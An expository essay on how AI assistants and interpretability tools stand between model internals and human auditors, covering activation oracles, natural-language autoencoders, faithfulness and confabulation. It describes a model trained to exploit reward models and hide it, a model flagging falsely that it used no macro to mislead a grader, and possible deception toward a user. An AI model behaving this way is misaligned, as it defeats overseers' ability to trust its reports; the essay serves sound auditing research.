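# Risks when an AI assistant sits between interpretability evidence and human auditors

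## How findings from inside a model reach a human auditor

An alignment audit checks an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs one before it releases a new model. Much of the work is reading what the model writes. But a language model also computes much that never appears in its writing, so interpretability researchers build tools to examine the numbers inside the model while it processes text. A person cannot read those numbers directly, and even after a tool has made them legible, there are far too many for one person to read. Auditors therefore increasingly use another language model to put the numbers into words, search the results and draft the findings.

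The *target model* is the model under audit, and the *auditor* is the person who must judge it. The *assistant* is the language model, or chain of language models, between them. The auditor mostly sees the assistant's account of the evidence and has to decide how far to trust it.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and updates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token is there. By the last layer, it contains what the model needs to predict the next token, and the interesting computation happens in between. An *activation*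 is the list at one layer and one token. A prompt of a hundred tokens in a model with sixty layers produces six thousand activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

A *readout* is what a tool reports about an activation, before anyone summarises it. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier for a single property. A researcher collects activations from texts that have the property and from texts that lack it, then fits a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe's readout is a score for that property alone, so a researcher has to think of a property, such as being written in French, before building a probe to detect it.

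A *sparse autoencoder* does not need such a question in advance. It learns a large dictionary of components and is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately as a sum of a few of them. A component may correspond to something a person can name, such as numbers that end in 91. To label it, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is most active. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that labeling is sometimes difficult and that the dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. If a language model writes the labels, it already stands between the auditor and the evidence before anyone asks for a summary.

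A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation at a given layer affects what the model goes on to write, averaged over a thousand prompts. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to produce it. In a model with a trained disposition to write malicious code, the highly ranked words included "secretly" and "trick". These words are suggestive, but they don't show who is tricking whom, and a reader will be tempted to assume an answer.

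### Tools that answer in sentences

A *verbaliser* is a language model that has learned to describe activations in words. One that answers questions about them is an *activation oracle*. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read, the target model, with small add-on weights. The prompt to the oracle contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and an ordinary question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The researchers add the target model's activations at the placeholders, early in the oracle's processing, after rescaling them to match the size of the oracle's own. The oracle then answers as it would any prompt.

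The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. One test, harder than the training tasks, used target models that had learned to play the word game Taboo, hinting at a secret word without saying it. From activations alone, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

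Researchers have since varied which layers' activations they feed the oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses one fixed layer, while *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses every layer at once. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers ask the oracle whether the target model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. They put the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. More generally, the question itself gives the oracle a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that if an auditor asks whether the target model took a user to be Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer without reading the activation.

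A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in text without being asked a question about it. It has two halves, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a special token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. It keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, with a final step that converts its output into a vector of the right kind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back.

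The round trip exists because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, and so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. What researchers can measure is how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original. The reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description that the verbaliser $AV$ writes of it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to get back to $h$. Subtract the attempt from the original number by number, square the differences, add them up, and average over many activations and many descriptions. Since a raw loss is hard to interpret, the researchers convert it into the *fraction of variance explained*:

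$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always returning the average. This does not mean that 70% of the sentences in the description are true, because the score only measures how closely the reconstructed vectors match the original ones.

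Unmodified copies of the target model are bad at this, because the verbaliser has never received a mid-layer activation as an input and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They then fine-tuned both halves on those lists, which alone brings the score to around 0.3 or 0.4. They concede that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and builds unknown biases into the descriptions. After the warm-up, the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, with more reward for smaller reconstruction error and a penalty for drifting away from readable prose. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

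The loss does not require a description to be true, or even to be about the activation in any sense a reader would recognise. When the researchers test the descriptions against facts they already know, they find that the descriptions become more informative as training goes on, though some details remain plainly false. The training objective does not guarantee this improvement.

### From activation to judgement

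A finding from inside the target model reaches the auditor in several steps. A tool turns an activation into a readout, a person or an automated system retrieves the readouts that seem to matter, a summary condenses them, and the auditor judges the result. Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) illustrate each step.

The first step is to choose which activations to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from fifty random tokens in each of the model's responses. The layer also matters. In a separate experiment, natural-language autoencoders that read a layer just before the middle of a model picked up mentions of its hidden motive, while those reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Next, the verbaliser writes a readout for each of the fifty activations. It samples its words with some randomness, so a second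 run on the same activation can produce a different readout.

Another language model searched the readouts by grading each one for signs of evaluation awareness, and the researchers flagged a response if any of its fifty readouts qualified. They compared the grader's results with their own marking of 186 readouts and found 97% agreement, which supports the grader's reliability but doesn't show whether the readouts were right. Anthropic summarizes the results as percentages, writing that the readouts indicate awareness on 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

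The technical paper warns against reading figures such as 26% as the model's actual degree of belief, and recommends using them only to compare one condition with another. It calls the any-of-fifty rule arbitrary, and adding more tokens to the sample can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged. The gap between 26% and less than 1% is much more informative than the 26% alone, but a reader who sees the 26% without the sampling rule has no way to know this.

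An assistant can do three jobs in this chain. It may *verbalise*, turning activations into text. It may *investigate* as an agent that chats with the target model, runs interpretability tools, forms a hypothesis and selects what to examine next. Or it may *write the report* that the auditor reads. Each job needs a different check. An auditor can compare a verbaliser's claims about the input text with the text itself, but checking an investigator requires knowing what it chose not to examine, and checking a report requires comparing it with the readouts it is based on. One model can do all three jobs, or several can work in sequence, each from the previous one's prose.

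### Why auditors use an assistant

The most obvious reason auditors use AI assistants is the volume of evidence. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to do most of the reading. It warned that the AI agents it used were often unreliable and might have made errors the team had not caught.

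That investigation used only written transcripts. Internal evidence adds much more text to review. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so reading a ten-thousand-token transcript at a single layer produces about five million tokens of description, as much text as dozens of novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard ten thousand tokens as roughly the practical limit for reading a transcript in full, based only on the compute required.

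Audits also take human labour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents Anthropic's autonomous auditing agents and explains that they were motivated by how long human audits take and how hard those audits are to validate. Researchers can run an agent on the same investigation many times to measure how often it succeeds, which few organisations could afford to do with human experts.

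Anthropic writes that sparse autoencoders and similar tools produce complex objects that trained researchers must interpret carefully, whereas anyone can read a paragraph. Plain text is also convenient for other language models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents can search, cluster and summarise the descriptions in bulk. Tools with readable output therefore tend to lead to more AI assistants being used to process it.

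Anthropic already used natural-language autoencoders in its 2026 pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the readouts showed it treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated only the prompt into English. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model had used a macro despite instructions not to, and had put a flag in its script declaring that it used none. The readouts described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. Auditing agents are also part of the process. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit with a person and an automated agent working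 together.

Demand for evidence from inside models is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and towards work that could help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in the real world, and investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026), published a day earlier, cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that how well they work and what their limits are is poorly understood.

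### The case of 491 and 492

An episode from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how much the wording of a finding can matter. Anthropic's automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored a tool's result when it was surprising or inaccurate. To investigate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a conversation in which a user asks the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions stated that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, and also told it to report results accurately.

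Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 but did not tell the user that the tool had returned a different result for the calculation they had asked for.

The text of the conversation cannot settle whether this was deception, so the researchers turned to the natural-language autoencoder. Its readouts suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before the tool ran, then used this stored result instead of the tool's when it answered. The readouts also contained references to deception and to an awareness that something was incorrect, which appeared at the token where the model gave its answer but at none of the tokens before it.

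The researchers treated that position as significant. If the model had planned to deceive the user, some trace of the plan should have appeared before the act. They found none, and concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy as it produced it, without having planned it.

The researchers then checked the account with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder component contributed to a particular output. The graph showed components for "ends with 91" active across the original problem, before any tool call, and a component for "ends in 92" active on the tool's output. The model used both when it wrote its answer, but relied more on the "ends with 91" components. This independent method showed the same mechanism without using a language model to describe the activations.

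The check confirms only that the model computed 491 early and that this answer outweighed the tool's. A component for numbers ending in 91 is not evidence about deception either way. The claim that the model did not plan to deceive rests on where a few words appeared in the readouts and where they didn't. The readouts are short descriptions of a single layer, so a word's absence is weak evidence. The researchers' interpretation is still the more natural one, but it is an inference, as they acknowledge.

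Suppose an assistant summarizes all this for an auditor and writes, "Internal evidence shows that the model knew its answer conflicted with the tool and deceived the user." Every part of that sentence has a source in the readouts, but it omits where the references to deception appear, which was the researchers' whole basis for thinking that the model had planned nothing. The auditor would conclude that a model about to ship had deliberately deceived a user. The assistant could just as easily make the opposite mistake and write, "The model relied on its own correct arithmetic, as attribution graphs confirm." That is also accurate, but the auditor would never learn that the word "deception" came up. A faithful summary would mention the references to deception and add one clause saying that they appear only at the answer token.

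### Auditing games

Nobody can score a summary of the 491 case with confidence, because nobody knows what, if anything, the model intended. An *auditing game* avoids this problem. Researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and train it to avoid revealing the flaw. They then test whether an auditor or an agent can find the flaw with a given set of tools, and they can score the result because they know what the flaw is. Anthropic has released a collection of 56 such models under the name AuditBench.

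Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced the best-known target in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The target's hidden objective is to do whatever it predicts *reward models* will score highly, whether or not this serves the user. Reward models are systems that score a language model's answers during training and so steer what it learns.

Its makers instilled this in two stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly by a group at the University of Oxford, that claimed to catalogue 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some of these biases are silly, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt someone, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The makers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases in its answers and to conceal this.

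To win, an investigator must discover that the target knows about these biases in reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing the chocolate, or even listing a dozen such oddities, is not enough without the motive that connects them. This distinction is useful for studying assistants because a report can be accurate in every detail and still miss the underlying explanation.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game, language models filled nearly every role. The target was a Claude model. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already encoded the content of the fictitious Oxford paper before it read any activations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen partly because it lacked knowledge of the original auditing game, investigated and wrote the reports. Claude Opus 4.6 graded them against a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated by grading 22 reports themselves.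 Agents with a natural-language autoencoder won more often than agents without one, but still lost most of the time. No human auditor had to decide whether to believe the reports in these runs.

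## What it means for an explanation of model internals to be faithful

In an auditing game, researchers can check a report against the flaw they planted in the model. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for a production model, so an auditor reading a description of its activations first needs to know what would make that description correct.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) calls an explanation *faithful* when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. An explanation can be more or less faithful.

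Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other qualities. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and a verbaliser's training keeps its prose fluent whether or not the content is right. An explanation is *useful* if it helps researchers discover something. The readouts that treated an English-speaking user as Russian led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, and would have done so even if half their details had been wrong. An explanation is *sufficient for reconstruction* if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, and the training of a natural-language autoencoder rewards this quality.

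An explanation can be true but uninformative. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and proposes measuring how informative a claim is by $-\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of activations it is true of. A claim that is true of every activation therefore scores zero. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, in practice, the oracles' answers were often too vague to falsify, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for specifics.

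### Three kinds of claim

One paragraph from a verbaliser can mix claims that need different checks. In the Russian case, "the user mentions vodka" is about the input text, "the model represents the user as a native Russian speaker" is about the model's internal state, and "the model answered in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker" is about what caused its behaviour.

Anyone with the transcript can check a claim about the input. However, a claim can be true of the text but not of the activation, because an activation doesn't necessarily retain every detail of the preceding text.

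Checking a claim about what the model represents requires another method of reading the activation, such as a probe. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently built a system much like a natural-language autoencoder and tested it on simple arithmetic. The descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10 or 12, regardless of the right answer. A linear probe on the same activations read the first digit of the answer perfectly on problems of medium difficulty, so the verbaliser had missed information that was present. The opposite error, which is harder to spot, can occur when a verbaliser is able to infer the question from the activation. It may then solve the problem itself while writing the description, and the reader will credit the target model with an answer it had not reached.

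Researchers may confirm that a state exists but give it the wrong name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude believed it was in a test, so they changed conditions that ought to affect the belief, for instance by rewriting test prompts to look more like real use. Their measure of evaluation awareness generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. So the manipulations support the existence of a state that differs between tests and real use, but leave open whether "belief that this is a test" describes it.

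Testing a causal claim requires an intervention, in which researchers change the model's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment that Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a component for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a component for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first component had not stood for Texas, the swap would probably not have produced the predicted answer. One weakness of the method is that the components belonged to a substitute model trained to imitate the original, although the researchers measured the effect on the original's answers. The method also takes a lot of labour for each prompt.

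Changing the input can also help test an explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt, the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" was not the deciding factor.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score is no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Their first premise is undisputed. The score compares vectors and does not measure whether a sentence is true.

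The argument also depends on the premise that a description can serve the reconstructor merely by picking out the right activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two clauses. One links the state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause *identifies* the state, which may be all the reconstructor needs, but an auditor would quote the second, which *characterises* it. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness who remembers the suspect's shirt can help the police find him without knowing what he did that night.

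The argument depends mostly on a further premise, that a false description can score as well as a true one. If a description says the model is estimating the reader's social class when it is actually softening bad news, its score differs from that of the true description only as far as the different wording changes the rebuilt vector. If the vector barely changes, the false description scores about as well as the true one. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments of their own.

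Chalnev had the verbaliser describe 1,000 activations, rebuilt a vector from each description and looked for the nearest original. The nearest was the correct one 95.7% of the time, and the correct one was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. Yet when a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. That description is specific enough to pick the activation out of 1,000, but it gets the people and the objects wrong. Chalnev took the retrieval figures mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

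Denamganaï measured both abilities on the same descriptions, using a released natural-language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The reconstructor stood in for a human monitor. It scored each candidate description by how close the rebuilt vector came to the real activation. This gave it a large advantage over a human monitor, who cannot compare anything with the real activation. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In a separate test, the right description was enough to identify its activation from among 40 in 95% of cases.

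Denamganaï then had another language model write rival explanations that each changed one claim. In one, a user's concern with trademark compliance became concern with copyright compliance. The original beat these rivals only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%, and with just 35 conversations the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%. Making one claim false added an average of 0.06 degrees to the angle between the reconstructed and real activations. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, so rewording affected the reconstruction far more than a false claim did.

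This result may make the tool look somewhat worse than it is, because Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's description as true, and verbalisers get many specifics wrong. When the original claim was false, even a perfect judge would have had no basis for preferring either option, which pulls the average towards 50%. The test also covered only claims that the transcript could settle.

The strongest support for the argument comes from an experiment that does not depend on this assumption. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, trained two systems on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm-up, with Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking. For the other, they asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. After reinforcement learning, the first system explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though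 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible when checked against the text. An auditor with only these reconstruction scores could not have told which system to believe.

Zhang and Turner suggest how this is possible. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the part of a description that deals with the final token, so the rest can be almost anything. A system they trained on the final-token part alone explained 67% of the variance.

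### Two replies

Anthropic tells general readers that explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests against known facts support this for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the system for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, so the tests are better suited to comparing verbalisers with each other than to showing that a verbaliser reveals something hidden.

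Zhang and Turner found the reverse for plausibility. In their ordinary system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm-up to 7.6% at the end of training. Their model was much smaller than Claude and they used little data, which may explain the difference. But the two findings are compatible, because a more detailed description gives a grader more to work with and also contains more mistakes.

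Some evidence suggests that reconstruction is sensitive to truth on average. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims about the input one at a time, removing a true claim damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim close to the topic did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak test of individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think closeness explains the whole pattern, because true claims are usually the closest of all. This seems right to me given the evidence, though closeness to the truth is still somewhat useful to an auditor who wants only the theme.

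The other reply is more serious because it concerns causes. Researchers can edit a description, rebuild activations from the original and edited versions, and add the difference to the target model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this at the end of a line of verse about a carrot, where the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description around a mouse, and the steering changed the model's rhyme about half the time. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely.

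A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The behaviour was brittle, and they could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface, but the result is hard to explain as the model repeating a word.

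Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out states that influence behaviour, but they deny that this settles what those states are. A belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions and a plain disposition towards even numbers could all respond to the same steering. They add that the model's behaviour under steering supported the description, while the reconstruction score did not, since it would have been just as high for a false description of the same region.

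I think this answers the reply as a defence of the score, but it doesn't weaken steering as a test, which Šekrst and Geld recommend. An auditor could edit the clause about a state's purpose and mark it as unverified if the reconstruction does not change. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts. Šekrst and Geld are less convincing when they conclude that such checks are unavailable for hidden objectives and deception, the cases auditors care about most. An unspoken interest in rewards is a modest example of a hidden motive, and the researchers learned something about it by steering. But auditors have no known correct answer to check against in those cases, so several accounts of a motive can pass the same test.

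### Crossing truth with grounding

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, turned the argument into an audit of individual claims. Change one claim in a description, leave everything else alone, and run the edited text through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation gets clearly worse, the reconstruction depended on that claim, and the claim is *grounded*. In symbols,

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}, \qquad \Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

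where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the version rebuilt from the description $z$, and the cosine measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. The floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. The description $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ flipped. A claim counts as grounded if the drop $\Delta \tilde r(c)$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

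Grounding is a fact about the reconstructor, and a grounded claim can be false. Dingeto therefore checks truth separately, which gives four combinations.

The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from a released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, run on ordinary web text. The descriptions reconstructed well, with a score of 0.84, but only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made clean edits only 68% of the time. It failed mostly by rewriting surrounding text as well, and this inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The published figures come from an editor that made clean edits 99% of the time.

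Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction often misses content that the activation encodes. In a control test, it recovered an encoded topic only 28% of the time. Adjusting the 2% for this recovery rate would still leave more than nine in ten claims ungrounded, though nobody knows whether the same correction applies to specific claims. Redundancy could also hide some grounding, because flipping one of two sentences that carry the same fact may have little effect on the reconstruction.

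The score seems to come from the gist. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words left 4%. Much of the missing detail was probably never in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts at about 6% after correction for chance, compared with 18% for the gist at the same positions. Under these conditions, the particular people and dates that a verbaliser names are mostly guesses.

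### Private codes

Dingeto found a stranger failure using synthetic data, where the truth about every activation is known exactly. Small models learned stories built from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the activation after the object and before the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser described her as being at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. This description scored 0.94. Changing "Mia", the only correct detail, barely affected the score. Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it, although all three were false and the activation could not have held any information about the activity. The verbaliser and reconstructor had trained together and had come to use these words as signals whose meanings no outside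 reader could know. Dingeto calls this a *private code*, and found such codes in all five runs of standard training.

To test whether a code is private, Dingeto replaced the original reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on that verbaliser's output. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the fall was not simply due to the new reconstructor being worse.

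There is little evidence of such codes in the verbalisers that auditors use now. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions, and the median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation. I don't think these results settle the question, because a code could survive paraphrasing. If "market" has come to stand for a forest, "bazaar" might stand for one too, and the description would pass the test. Dingeto's method of classifying descriptions by both truth and grounding would catch this, but only where someone knows the truth.

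### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto found that rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims did not help. The verbaliser raised its score by restructuring sentences, but the separate audit showed no improvement. Pulling the target model's activations towards their own reconstructions was worse because it erased content that probes could previously detect.

What did work was to train the target model itself. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds simple linear predictors during the model's training and penalises the model when they cannot read chosen content from its activations:

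$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{readability}}$$

Here $L_{\text{language}}$ is the usual language-modelling loss, $L_{\text{readability}}$ measures how badly the predictors recover the chosen content from the activation, and $w$ sets the weight of the readability loss. Training adjusts the model and the predictors together to make the total small. After this training, freshly trained verbalisers stated the chosen content in the synthetic stories correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The model's language ability barely declined.

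On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, the results were more mixed. Stated words were true 44% of the time, up from 6%, but many claims were still grounded and false. New probes did better than the verbaliser. They ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for probes on a model without the extra training.

Dingeto also tested what happens when someone inserts false claims into a description, choosing them to keep the reconstruction score high. These claims lowered the score about 87% less than false claims usually do. Probes on the specially trained model still ranked truths above lies 95% of the time, while those on the ordinary model did no better than chance. Auditors should therefore not rely on the reconstruction score to detect false claims.

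A serious limitation of the method for auditing is that somebody must choose the content in advance. The trained model had no advantage on words outside the chosen set. Most of the benefit also wore off within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. And the model may not use the content that can be read from its activations. When Dingeto altered that content in the activation, behaviour barely changed. RECAP is therefore a way to verify claims about what a model represents, but not claims about what causes its behaviour.

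### An invented example with ten claims

Suppose a customer writes to a rail company's chatbot to demand a refund after a delay. A verbaliser describes one activation from just before the reply, making ten claims. Suppose also that we know whether each claim is true.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The customer wants a refund. The journey was by train. The reply will open with an apology. | The customer writes in English. The delay was over two hours. The customer missed a connection. The customer has complained before. |
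| **False** | The customer is threatening to sue. | The train left from Leeds. The model plans to refuse the refund. |

Seven of the ten claims are true and four are grounded, but only three are both. An auditor who kept only the grounded claims would raise the share of true ones from 70% to 75%, but would discard four true claims. Those four may be lucky guesses, they may repeat information found elsewhere in the description, or the test may have been too insensitive to detect them.

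The explanation says the customer threatened to sue, but the customer threatened to go to the newspapers. The reconstructor may be using this false claim to recover the angry tone. If an independent reconstructor also relies on the claim, it is an ordinary near miss, but if only the original reconstructor does, it looks more like a private code.

The counts also give every claim equal weight, which no auditor would. Getting the station wrong is harmless, but the claim that the model plans to refuse the refund is the one that would end up in a report. Of the ten claims, it is the only one about the model's intentions, and nothing in the transcript before the reply can confirm or refute it.

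### From a description to a whole report

Auditors mostly read an assistant's report on many such descriptions. The report is faithful if it is accurate and complete. It is accurate if its claims about the target model are true and no stronger than the evidence allows, and complete if it includes every finding that would change the auditor's judgement.

A report can easily be accurate but incomplete. An assistant could report only the three claims that are true and grounded. But suppose readouts from later tokens describe the model as recognising that the customer is also owed compensation, which the reply never mentions. Leaving that out would make the report worthless to someone auditing for honesty. A complete report includes qualifications as well as findings. In the case of 491 and 492, the auditor needed to know where in the response the references to deception appeared.

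A report can also be faithful to the readouts but wrong about the model. If a verbaliser wrongly outputs "the model plans to refuse the refund" and the assistant copies it, the assistant has summarised its evidence accurately and the mistake is the verbaliser's. Šekrst and Geld suggest putting identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, and marking any untested claim about a state's purpose as a hypothesis. This would at least stop a guess from being presented as a finding by the time it reaches the auditor.

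An auditor can check a report's accuracy line by line against the readouts it cites, but this doesn't show whether the report is complete. To find what it left out, the auditor has to go back to the material that the assistant was there to save them from reading.

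## Confabulation: claims that the evidence does not contain

An auditor who checks a report against its readouts will still miss errors in the readouts themselves. *Confabulation* means presenting a claim as a finding when the evidence does not contain it. The word comes from neurology, where it refers to patients filling gaps in memory with false details they believe, so it implies no intent to deceive.

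An assistant can confabulate at two points. A verbaliser confabulates when it describes something that isn't in the activation. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found readouts that quoted "Here is a verse that's short and sweet" as an earlier line, though it appears nowhere in the prompt. A summariser confabulates later, when it adds claims that aren't in the readouts or states as fact what they support only weakly. An auditor can catch a summariser's additions by checking the readouts, but not a verbaliser's inventions, which look the same as everything else in the readout.

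### How often verbalisers invent

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 on text like that used in pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the verbaliser's claims that the text could confirm or refute, judged each one, and sorted them by specificity. The researchers found Haiku generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

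The verbaliser's claims about themes were right far more often than its claims about entities or details. Zhang and Turner, in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, give Anthropic's figures as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean historical records, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a claim about the theme, "the text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" is about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the verbaliser said that the Korean passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals. The passage didn't mention them, though they would have been a natural source to cite.

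This is partly because activations preserve the gist better than the particulars, as Dingeto's probe results suggested. Themes are also easier to get right by luck. "The text is about Korean history" is true of many more passages than "the text mentions Jungjong", so a verbaliser that recovers only the rough topic will do better on themes than on details. An auditor who trusts only themes gets more reliable claims, but each claim rules out fewer possibilities.

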